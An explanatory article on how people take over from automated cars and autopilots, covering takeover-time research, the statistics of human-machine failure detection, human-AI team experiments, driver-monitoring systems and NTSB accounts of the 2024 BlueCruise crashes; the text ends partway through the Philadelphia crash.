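The co-pilot of Air France Flight 447 moved the controls within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, but the crew never regained control of the aircraft. Researchers usually stop timing a takeover when the person first brakes, steers or presses a button. A quick first action helps only if it is the right one and the person can manage what comes next.

### The steps of a takeover

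Someone taking over has to notice a problem, look back at the road or the instruments, understand the situation, choose a response, act, and stabilize the vehicle. The table uses the example of a driver whose car is heading for a stopped vehicle.

| Step | What the driver does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears an alert or senses that something is wrong | There is no alert, or she mistakes its meaning |
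| Look back | Moves her eyes from a screen to the road | She looks at the dashboard first |
| Understand | Realises that the vehicle ahead has stopped and her own car isn't braking | She sees the vehicle but expects her car to brake |
| Choose | Decides whether to brake or change lanes | She picks a lane that another car is using |
| Act | Moves her hands and feet to the controls and uses them | She starts too late |
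| Stabilise | Settles at a safe speed and position | She overcorrects and swerves |

The steps can overlap or change order. A driver may grab the wheel when an alert sounds and only then look up to see what caused it.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines takeover time as the time from a takeover request or critical event until the driver intervenes. In many studies, a driver counts as having intervened once she turns the wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way, which she can do before she knows whether the next lane is free.

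Takeover quality is how well a driver handles the vehicle after taking control. Researchers measure how hard she brakes and swerves, how much she wanders in her lane, and how close she comes to a collision. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in a 2014 simulator study that drivers needed roughly 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over, far longer than a typical takeover time. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) lists other problems that simulator studies have found after a period of automation, including delayed responses and more aggressive manoeuvres to avoid hazards.

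### Requests, silent failures and voluntary returns

In a requested takeover, the system alerts the person to take control, so she knows at once that she must act. In a silent failure, there is no alert, and she has to notice the need to act herself. In a voluntary return, she takes control because she wants to, perhaps to leave the motorway at the next exit, and can check her mirrors first. A takeover time measured in one of these situations may not accurately predict takeover times in the others.

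Pilots can take a long time to notice a silent failure. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews a 1968 simulator study in which an autopilot failed during final approaches. In 216 cases it stopped controlling the aircraft, and the pilots missed 39 of them. In another 216 it made the aircraft drift slowly, and they missed only 5. Without a caution light, they took about 16 seconds on average to detect that the autopilot had stopped, but about 7 seconds to detect a drift. An autopilot that stops working may produce no visible error until something disturbs the aircraft.

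Some of the pilots who noticed a failure responded wrongly. They misjudged which axis of movement had failed, switched off the autopilot for the wrong axis, or disengaged the whole autopilot. In a 1997 study of 24 pilots, the slowest took about five seconds to respond when the aircraft suddenly rolled, but took more than four minutes when an instrument showing the aircraft's attitude drifted slowly.

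Experiments disagree about whether people notice failures sooner when they are controlling something by hand. In tracking experiments in the late 1970s, Colleen Kessel and Christopher Wickens consistently found that they do. But Arye Ephrath and Renwick Curry found the opposite with 15 professional pilots landing a simulator. The pilots detected failures faster when the failed axis was under automatic control, and missed failures only on an axis they were flying by hand. William Rouse suggested in 1981 that manual control helps if it provides useful cues and leaves enough attention to use them. Landing an aircraft in bad weather may not leave pilots enough attention to do so.

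Recent evidence from driving favours manual control. In the simulator experiment reported in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision with automation than with manual control. Most responded to hazards proactively when driving manually.

### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeovers from Level 2 automation or higher, with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

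They compared conditions within the same experiment, which gives the best evidence of cause and effect. They also looked for correlations across all the studies, and built a statistical model that combined both. The table shows the model's estimates for a Level 3 car that makes an audible request to take over in an urgent situation, while the driver is doing a visual task with her hands free. No other road users affect her choice.

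| Change from this starting point | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 | 1.62 s |
| The request also includes vibration | 1.80 s |
| No visual side task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| No sound in the request | 2.66 s |
| She is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

"Urgent" here means that a collision is at most 8 seconds away or that researchers told people to react as fast as possible. Comparisons within experiments also showed effects of time pressure and handheld devices. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with a large time budget than with a small one, and 1.33 seconds longer when holding a device. Experience also had a large effect, since people were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Age had no consistent effect.

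A short takeover time isn't always a good result, because urgency affects it. Drivers with time to spare may use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so takeover time reflects both how fast they can respond and how fast they think they need to.

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied unhurried, non-emergency takeovers in a 2017 simulator experiment with 26 drivers. The car asked them to take control on a motorway at 70 miles an hour. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds to do so. The median was about 4.5 seconds when they had only been watching the road and about 6 when they had been reading. The average across the 25 earlier studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, which mostly used short deadlines, was 2.96 seconds.

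Their slowest driver might have been able to respond faster. But a designer who learns only how fast people can react in an emergency may give them too little time for an ordinary handover, and hurried drivers may take over badly. In several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers who had little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, with severe braking or steering.

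A newer meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* (Sekadakis and Yannis, 2025), supports this concern. It combined 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 driving and found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder acceleration in both directions, more variable lane position and moderately more crashes. Urgent situations produce both fast responses and crashes, so this doesn't mean that responding quickly causes crashes. A fair test would compare fast and slow responses to the same hazard with the same time available.

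The two meta-analyses agree that people take over more slowly when they have more time and faster when they get an alert, but they disagree about urgency and traffic. Sekadakis and Yannis found that takeover times were about 37 percent longer for urgent requests and shorter in heavier traffic. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for both. Sekadakis and Yannis's newer analysis treated the time budget separately, so "urgent" may mean something different there. Zhang and colleagues' result on time pressure is more convincing because it also appears when researchers vary the time budget within a single experiment. The effect of traffic is less certain, since few experiments compared takeovers with and without it.

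### Stopping for a stationary car

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 70 miles an hour (31.3 metres a second) when a stopped car becomes visible 200 metres ahead, and the system neither brakes nor sounds an alert. In 2024, cars using Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles in two fatal crashes.

If the driver brakes at a steady 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, her stopping distance once the brakes are on is

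v²/2a = 31.3²/(2 × 7) ≈ 70 metres

That leaves 130 metres, which the car covers in about 4.2 seconds. In that time she has to notice the stopped car, realise that her own car won't brake, decide what to do and start braking. Many takeover studies count the time budget up to the collision, which would make it 6.4 seconds here, but after 4.2 seconds braking can no longer prevent the crash. If she starts braking after 5 seconds, she hits the stopped car at about 43 miles an hour.

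In the urgent conditions that Zhang and colleagues collected, the average takeover time was 2.25 seconds. A driver who took that long would have almost two seconds to spare, but others could be much too slow. Estimating how many drivers would crash requires the distribution of individual times. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds around the overall average of 2.72 seconds can't provide this, because it measures how much the averages of experimental conditions differ.

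A rough calculation can still show how much the slow drivers matter. In 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean takeover time was about 1.12 times the median, which indicates a long tail of slow responses. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The standard deviation of those logarithms, σ, is then

σ = √(2 ln(mean/median)) ≈ 0.48

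The table applies this spread to three possible averages.

| Average takeover time | Drivers slower than 4.2 s | Time exceeded by the slowest 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 s | 6% | 6.1 s |
| 2.75 s | 13% | 7.5 s |
| 3.25 s | 22% | 8.9 s |

If drivers take 2.25 seconds on average, about one in 16 would start braking too late. Adding one second to the average more than triples that share. These figures illustrate the problem and do not predict crash rates. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to infer crash risk or to decide how much time is safe, because crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. A smooth curve fitted to data from alert volunteers would not include such cases.

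In most of the experiments, the car asked the driver to take over. The driver in this example gets no request, and at 200 metres she may not immediately see that the car ahead has stopped, so she could respond more slowly. If it is too late to stop, she might still be able to steer around the car, provided the next lane is clear.

Small changes in the situation have large effects. If the stopped car became visible at 300 metres, or if she were driving at 50 miles an hour, she would have more than 7 seconds before she had to brake.

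### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping systems, a form of Level 3 automation. It originally limited them to 60 kilometres an hour, but a later amendment allows up to 130. When the system signals the driver to take over, it must keep driving while it waits for a response. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must begin slowing to a stop, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. If there is a severe failure, it may begin slowing immediately.

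Ten seconds is more than twice the time available in the example above and longer than most measured takeover times, although some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study needed more. A car at 70 miles an hour covers about 313 metres in that time, so the system must either identify a problem well in advance or handle it while waiting for the driver. For a planned event, such as reaching the end of the stretch of road where the system can operate, the regulation requires the system to request a takeover early enough that the car can stop before reaching it if the driver doesn't respond.

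The regulation also requires the system to make an emergency manoeuvre itself when a collision is imminent, so the driver of a Level 3 car that comes upon a stopped vehicle shouldn't have to take over in 4.2 seconds. The 10-second minimum gives her time to return to driving, and the automatic stop protects her if she takes longer.

Neither provision helps if the system fails to detect that the driver needs to take over, because the 10 seconds start only when it issues a takeover request. The provisions also don't apply to Level 2 cars. Even after a request, a driver may take the wheel within 3 seconds but need more time to understand the traffic or steer steadily.

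### Seeing the obstacle and still hitting it

A driver who is looking at the road can still fail to take over. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees. Each person supervised a car that followed another at up to 70 kilometres an hour, steering and keeping its distance almost perfectly. After half an hour, the car ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing an inflatable car or a filled garbage bag.

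In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise, and the test car braked for the obstacle by itself. More than a third looked away from the road for over 8 seconds at least once. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared and, when asked afterwards to press the brake, pressed the accelerator.

The other two experiments tried to prevent this. Drivers received warnings if they looked away too much, and the car did not brake for the obstacle. In the second experiment, 16 people read a manual explaining the car's limits and their responsibility to intervene. In the third, 60 people had half an hour of training, during which they were told that the car did not detect objects on the road. Half of this group also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

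Drivers now spent much more time looking at the road, but 21 of the 76 still hit the obstacle. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help. In one experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers who had to do so crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who didn't have to. Many of those who crashed said they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it wouldn't.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) used the videos from these 76 drives to time each driver's response. The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the other car, and reappeared about 3 seconds ahead. Whether or not they had to hold the wheel, drivers looked surprised a median of more than 7 seconds before reaching the obstacle, but began to steer a median of less than 2 seconds before reaching it. Of the drivers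 who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

These results show that drivers can notice an obstacle without understanding that they have to act. They also support Nilsson's explanation that collisions happen under cruise control because drivers wait for the car to respond.

The evidence for this explanation has some weaknesses. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so whether they crashed could have influenced their answers. High trust alone was also not enough to cause a crash, since 25 of the 46 drivers who reported it avoided the obstacle. Attention mattered too. In the third experiment, 38 percent of those who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of the others. Almost everyone was looking ahead during the last two seconds, but looking earlier might have helped some drivers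 avoid a crash.

The experiments also had no comparison group of manual drivers. At 70 kilometres an hour, a driver who first noticed the obstacle 60 metres ahead would have had only about 1.7 seconds to start braking hard enough to stop, so some manual drivers might have hit it too. The study therefore shows that reminders and instructions did not make supervision reliable, but it does not show how many of the crashes automation caused.

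### How experiments distort takeover times

Participants in takeover studies usually know that the study is about automated driving, and many experience several takeovers in an hour. Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 92 tested the same people under more than one condition. People were about a second faster the second time, so averages over repeated trials can make a first takeover look quicker than it is. Drivers were also about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request to take over. A driver whose car has worked for months hasn't practiced recently and has no reason to expect a failure that day.

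Practice with one failure may not prepare people for another. In the second experiment on the Swedish track, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and 6 of the 16 drivers did not correct it. Fifteen minutes later, 5 drivers hit the garbage bag. The drift had shown them that the car could make mistakes, but not that it would not avoid an object in the road.

Simulators may distort the results in the opposite direction. Nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash, so drivers may feel less need to hurry than they would on a road. Only 5 of the 129 studies used real cars. More realistic simulators did not produce significantly different average times, but even the best simulator removes the danger. The test track had the same problem to some extent, because researchers sat in the back seat and one obstacle was inflatable. Some drivers who hit the garbage bag said they had thought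 a collision would be harmless in a controlled test.

Average takeover times can leave out the worst failures, because a person who never reacts has no takeover time to include. Suppose nine drivers start braking after 2 seconds and avoid a collision, while a tenth does nothing and crashes. If the calculation omits the tenth driver, the average takeover time is 2 seconds, but the catch rate is 90 percent. Giving every driver another second wouldn't necessarily prevent the crash, since the tenth driver might spend it waiting for the car to brake.

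## Whether a person and a machine together catch more failures

Even a driver who often fails to react will catch some of her car's failures. But a human monitor makes a machine safer only if she notices failures that the machine misses, and if she prevents more harm by stepping in when she should than she causes by stepping in needlessly.

### When either one can raise the alarm

Suppose a machine checks a process for failures while a person watches the same process. Either can raise the alarm, and every correct alarm leads to a correction in time. A failure then goes uncorrected only if both miss it. If the machine misses a share m of failures, the person misses a share h, and neither's misses depend on the other's, then

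share missed by the pair = m × h

A machine that misses 5 percent of failures and a person who misses 30 percent together miss 1.5 percent (0.05 × 0.30). The person is six times as likely as the machine to miss a failure but still catches 70 percent of the failures the machine misses.

This result assumes that the person's misses are independent of the machine's, but people who rely on a machine do not watch independently of it. If reliance raises her misses to 80 percent, the pair misses 4 percent, only slightly fewer than the machine would miss alone. A designer who tested her without the machine would have expected the pair to miss 1.5 percent.

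The two may also miss the same failures because they depend on the same evidence. Fog that hides a stopped lorry from a car's camera probably hides it from the driver too. The formula should therefore use her miss rate for the failures the machine has missed. That rate could be close to 100 percent even if she misses only 30 percent of failures overall.

In the flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students missed 3 percent of certain events when they had only the gauges, but 41 percent of the same events when they had an aid that failed to announce them. If people respond correctly to everything an aid announces, an aid that misses 5 percent of events would leave them missing about 2 percent, which is only slightly better than having no aid. If the aid missed more than about 7 percent, they would do worse with it than without it.

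### The price in false alarms

When either one can raise the alarm, the pair has more false alarms than either would alone. If the machine raises a false alarm in a share a of the checks where nothing is wrong, and the person in a share b, the pair's rate is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

With 5 percent for the machine and 1 percent for the person, this comes to 5.95 percent.

A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring the person and the machine to agree, as when a pilot shuts down an engine only if her own reading of the instruments supports the fire warning. The pair's false-alarm rate is then the product of their individual rates, 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 percent. But their detection rates are multiplied too. The machine detects 95 percent of failures and the person 70 percent, so the pair detects only 66.5 percent. It misses about a third of failures, more than either would miss alone.

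Most real pairs fall between these two rules. The machine sounds an alarm, and the person looks at her instruments and decides whether to act. She may also notice a failure when the machine is silent. If c is the share of true alarms she acts on, and s is the share of failures she notices without an alarm, then

share caught by the pair = (1 − m) × c + m × s

Suppose a machine misses 5 percent of failures, and a person monitoring it acts on 90 percent of its true alarms and notices 20 percent of the failures it misses. Together they catch 86.5 percent of failures. The machine would catch 95 percent if it could act on its own alarms. Letting a person overrule a machine can therefore increase misses, although the person may still be useful for rejecting false alarms.

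The alarm threshold affects the person's behaviour as well as the machine's. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, use Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it doesn't. False alarms reduce compliance (the "cry-wolf" effect), and misses reduce reliance. With a lower threshold, the machine misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms, so the person may ignore more of its alarms.

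Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to analyse the person and the machine as two detectors that receive noisy, partly correlated evidence. The person checks the evidence after the machine alerts her. In their model, the pair's performance depended heavily on how the machine's threshold interacted with the person's monitoring strategy. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the machine the best balance of hits and false alarms, but Sorkin and Woods found that this setting is not the best for the pair. They expected large gains from adjusting the threshold to the person's workload. For example, a person with time to check only a few alarms an hour may catch more failures if the machine raises fewer alarms.

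According to Wickens and Colcombe, the 1985 analysis also showed that a pair may outperform the person alone only when the machine's false alarms are relatively rare. From their own experiments, however, they concluded that misses were harmful enough to justify extra false alarms. Student pilots kept a cursor on a target by hand while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. The standard alert missed 10 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms in one experiment, and missed 4 conflicts but gave 16 false alarms in the other. The pilots complied less with the second alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task.

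However, more than half the aircraft in these experiments were on a conflicting course. Even the alert with more false alarms was right 42 times out of 58, so the pilots had good reason to keep paying attention to it. Alarms for rare failures are right much less often.

### Why most alarms for rare failures are false

When failures are rare, most of a machine's alarms are false, and most of a good monitor's interventions are unnecessary for the same reason. Suppose a machine detects 95 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong. If there is one failure in every 1,000 checks, then in 100,000 checks the machine raises 95 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 1.9 percent of its alarms are real.

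The general formula, an application of Bayes' theorem, is

share of alarms that are real = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of checks with a failure, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The table applies it to the machine and person from the earlier example, assuming that they work independently.

| Who raises the alarm | Failures missed | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real, with 1 failure per 1,000 checks |
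|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 5% | 5% | 1.9% |
| Person alone | 30% | 1% | 6.5% |
| Either one | 1.5% | 5.95% | 1.6% |
| Only both together | 33.5% | 0.05% | 57% |

Even a very sensitive warning system gives mostly false alarms when the events it detects are rare. In a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), Parasuraman and P. A. Hancock imagined a collision warning system for cars that detects 99.23 percent of impending collisions and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent. If one traffic event in 1,000 would lead to a collision, one alarm in 6 is real, and if one in 10,000 would, one alarm in 50 is real. If the designer then lowers the threshold to detect 99.9 percent of collisions, one alarm in 286 is real.

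Parasuraman and Hancock thought that more than half of a system's alarms should be real if people are to attend to them, and they showed how a designer could choose a threshold to reach any such target. When one event in 1,000 is dangerous, the threshold has to be very high for 80 percent of alarms to be real. By their equations, the same sensitive system would then miss about 7 percent of impending collisions, up from less than 1 percent. A driver who had come to trust the warnings might not notice the danger herself when the system missed it.

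Realistic figures for p are hard to obtain. Parasuraman and Hancock used a simulation based on 35,689 pairs of vehicles on a motorway in Albuquerque, which suggested 173 crashes for every million times the vehicle in front stopped. But the drivers in that traffic were already avoiding collisions. A designer needs to know how often a crash would have followed if they had done nothing, and that figure is unknown.

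An alarm that is usually false can still be useful, depending partly on what the person has to do in response. In the example with one failure per 1,000 checks, a failure is about 19 times as likely after an alarm as before it, but 98 in 100 alarms are false. That justifies looking at the instruments, particularly if looking takes a second, but not braking hard in traffic.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

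Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed using expected value to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Counting errors isn't enough, because missing an engine fire does far more harm than checking a gauge unnecessarily. The expected-value calculation requires the miss and false-alarm rates of the person and of the machine, the probability of a failure, and the benefits of right decisions and harms of wrong ones.

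If correct decisions count as costing nothing, the expected cost of each check is

p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

The better choice is whichever has the lower total. In the example above, the machine misses fewer failures than the person but has more false alarms. With one failure per 1,000 checks, the two cost the same when

0.001 × (0.30 − 0.05) × cost of a miss = 0.999 × (0.05 − 0.01) × cost of a false alarm

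The machine is the better choice when a miss is more than about 160 times as bad as a false alarm, and the person is the better choice when the ratio is lower. If failures were ten times rarer, that threshold would rise to about 1,600, even if neither detector changed.

Sheridan and Parasuraman noted that their method can also compare modes of automation, and the same calculation works for a person and a machine together. In this example, if the two judge independently, requiring both to agree before raising an alarm gives the lowest expected loss when a miss is less than about 174 times as bad as a false alarm. Letting either raise the alarm is best above about 271 times, and the machine alone is best between those values. The person alone is never the best option, although she would do better than the machine alone at low ratios.

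The answer changes considerably if the person relies on the machine. If she misses 80 percent of the failures that the machine misses, and her false-alarm rate stays the same, adding her as a second source of alarms is worthwhile only when a miss costs at least about 950 times as much as a false alarm, not counting her wages.

The criterion is reliable only if the designer uses accurate rates. Rates measured separately for the person and the machine will mislead the designer if the person behaves differently once the machine is running. The person's miss rate for rare failures is also difficult to measure. With one failure per 10,000 checks, the designer would need about 100,000 checks to observe 10 failures. Some people would also reject averages where a single miss could be catastrophic, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discussed criteria other than expected value.

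### A hypothetical comparison with manual control

What finally matters to passengers is how often accidents happen. If every failure that the monitor doesn't correct in time causes an accident, and nothing else does, then

accident rate = machine failure rate × (1 − catch rate)

The table uses invented figures for a vehicle that people can drive by hand or supervise. The improved machine fails a tenth as often, but the person monitoring it relies on it more and catches a smaller share of its failures.

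| Arrangement | Machine failures | Catch rate | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | None | Not applicable | 1 per 15,000 hours |
| Early machine with a monitor | 1 per 1,000 hours | 90% | 1 per 10,000 hours |
| Improved machine with a monitor | 1 per 10,000 hours | 50% | 1 per 20,000 hours |
| Improved machine without a monitor | 1 per 10,000 hours | 0% | 1 per 10,000 hours |

The early machine is more dangerous than manual operation even though its monitor catches nine failures out of ten. The improved machine's monitor catches only half, yet that machine is safer than manual operation. The catch rate alone therefore doesn't determine whether automation is safe. The monitor is still worth having, because without her the improved machine would also be more dangerous than manual operation, as the last row shows.

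To match manual operation, the monitor must catch at least

1 − (hours between machine failures / hours between manual accidents)

If manual operation fails once in 15,000 hours and the early machine fails once in 1,000, a monitor must catch 1 − 1,000/15,000, or about 93 percent, of the machine's failures to match manual operation. For the improved machine, which fails once in 10,000 hours, she must catch 1 − 10,000/15,000, or about 33 percent. A machine that fails less than once in 15,000 hours is safer than manual operation even if nobody catches its failures. The most dangerous period may therefore come early, when a machine fails often enough to need an excellent monitor but rarely enough that she has begun to rely on it.

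The formula leaves out accidents that the monitor causes by stepping in when nothing is wrong, as the crew of the DC-9 at Denver did when they abandoned a normal take-off. If she intervenes unnecessarily once in 100 hours, and one in 1,000 of these interventions causes an accident, this adds one accident per 100,000 hours. The improved machine's total is then one per 16,700 hours, still slightly better than manual operation. If one in 500 causes an accident, the total is one per 14,300 hours, worse than manual operation.

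A comparison with real data would also have to cover the same conditions for the machine and for manual operation. If people use the machine mainly on quiet motorways and drive by hand in towns, the machine's record will look better than it should. Because accidents are rare, chance can also distort the comparison. In 200,000 hours, the improved machine would have about 10 accidents and manual operation about 13, a difference too small to show which was safer.

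### Experiments with people and AI systems

Calculations like these show what could happen when a person joins a machine, but experiments can test what usually happens. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, an AI system performed alone, and the two performed together. Most involved choosing among fixed options, such as deciding whether a hotel review was fake.

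The meta-analysis measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, both with the same design and the same AI accuracy.

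| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

In more than 95 percent of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to overrule the AI. The participants judging hotel reviews did little better than guessing, so they probably rejected much of the AI's good advice. Wickens and Colcombe cite Parasuraman's 1987 paper for a similar pattern with older automation, in which a person with a highly reliable aid does better than she would alone but worse than if she had always followed the aid.

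This result weakens the argument that a human monitor is justified because two heads are better than one. Companies mostly automate tasks that a machine does better than a person, and in that situation the combination did worse than the machine alone.

But the experiments mostly measured average accuracy on a stream of separate cases, not the detection of rare failures in a continuous process. Vaccaro and colleagues say that a person may still be worth including if she prevents rare but very serious errors. Suppose an AI system makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, and one of them would kill someone. A person who prevents that error but adds five trivial ones makes the combination much safer, even though its average accuracy falls.

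The loss may also depend on which studies were available at the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, objected that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical study was one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), while without feedback they did slightly worse (−0.17). The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and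 −0.31 without).

The evidence that feedback helps overall is tentative, since the plausible range for the difference just includes zero. No study in the set gave feedback to some people and not others, so another difference between the studies could explain the result, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Even if feedback does help overall, it may do little for someone monitoring a very reliable machine, who sees few failures and may never learn about missed ones that did no harm.

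Newer AI systems have not removed the gap. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier one. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so the data may contain errors.

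Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in that analysis included a measurement of the AI working alone. The others can show that AI helps people, but not whether people with AI do better than the AI alone.

The evidence of a benefit is stronger when people and machines judge separately and someone combines their answers afterwards. Berger and colleagues say that gains from combining independent judgements statistically are well documented. In medicine, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that included both people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different errors that cancelled out. A hospital can preserve this advantage by asking a doctor for her diagnosis before she sees the machine's. A driver supervising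 a car can't judge separately this way, because she sees what the car is doing before she decides whether it is wrong.

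## Ways to help people monitor and take over

A driver can't judge independently of her car, so designers try to make her better at monitoring it. They can direct her attention with alerts or artificial test signals, give part of the task back to her, let her experience the automation's failures, or have her practise driving without it.

### Cameras and alerts

A driver-monitoring system looks for signs that the driver is attending to the road and alerts her if it doesn't find them. If she doesn't respond, the alerts get stronger, and some cars eventually slow down or stop. Older systems only sense whether she is applying a little force to the steering wheel. Newer ones use a camera to track her eyes and head.

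Force on the wheel is a poor sign of attention. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016. The car's Autopilot system was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during that time.

Drivers also learn how long they can ignore a reminder. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, recorded 14 people using Autopilot over several weeks. On average, they received a first warning to put their hands on the wheel every 3.2 miles. As the study went on, first warnings became more frequent, but drivers let them escalate about two-thirds less often. The alerts got drivers to put their hands back on the wheel, but drivers had apparently learned when they had to respond rather than to keep their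 attention on the road.

A camera is harder to get around because it measures where the driver is looking. The version of Ford's BlueCruise in the two fatal crashes of 2024 used one. If the driver looked away from the road for 5 seconds straight, the car displayed a warning, usually with a chime. If she still didn't look back, it added a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally braked. But looking at the road for 0.2 seconds restarted the 5-second timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and then back for 0.2 could therefore spend 96 percent of her time looking elsewhere without getting an alert.

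### The San Antonio crash

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling along Interstate 10 in San Antonio at about 75 miles an hour, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A Honda had stopped in the same lane for reasons investigators couldn't establish, though its driver was very drunk. The Ford hit it without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

The road was straight and lit, so an attentive driver could have seen the Honda about 12 seconds before reaching it. A woman driving ahead of the Ford had narrowly avoided the Honda by changing lanes. The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station.

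| Time before impact | What the driver did | What the monitoring system did |
|---|---|---|
| 29 seconds | Had looked away for at least 5 seconds | Gave a visual warning and a chime |
| 8 seconds | Had again looked away for at least 5 seconds | Gave a visual warning and a chime |
| Last 5 seconds | Looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road after each look for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds | Gave no alert and rated him attentive |

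None of his last three looks at the screen exceeded 2 seconds, the maximum recommended in US design guidelines for in-car devices. Together, though, they were dangerous because they left him looking at the road for only one second out of five, in glances too short for him to recognise a stopped car. The NTSB counts 14 to 20 seconds of looking away in the last 30, although the look that triggered the first alert must have begun slightly before those 30 seconds.

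The second alert came when the Honda was about 270 metres ahead. If the Ford could brake at 7 metres per second squared, as in the earlier stopping example, its driver had about 5.6 seconds to start braking and still stop in time. The alert ends only when the driver looks at the road, so he presumably looked up. If so, he looked up in time to stop, but still didn't notice the Honda or didn't realise it had stopped. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

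The car didn't respond to the Honda either. Above 65 miles an hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for vehicles its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes when a collision is imminent, was switched on but did not activate. Ford told the investigators that it wouldn't expect current systems using radar and cameras to identify a stationary car with enough confidence at high speed in the dark.

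### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 72 miles an hour through roadworks in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45. A Toyota had apparently broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped his Hyundai behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Hyundai, and the drivers of both stopped cars died.

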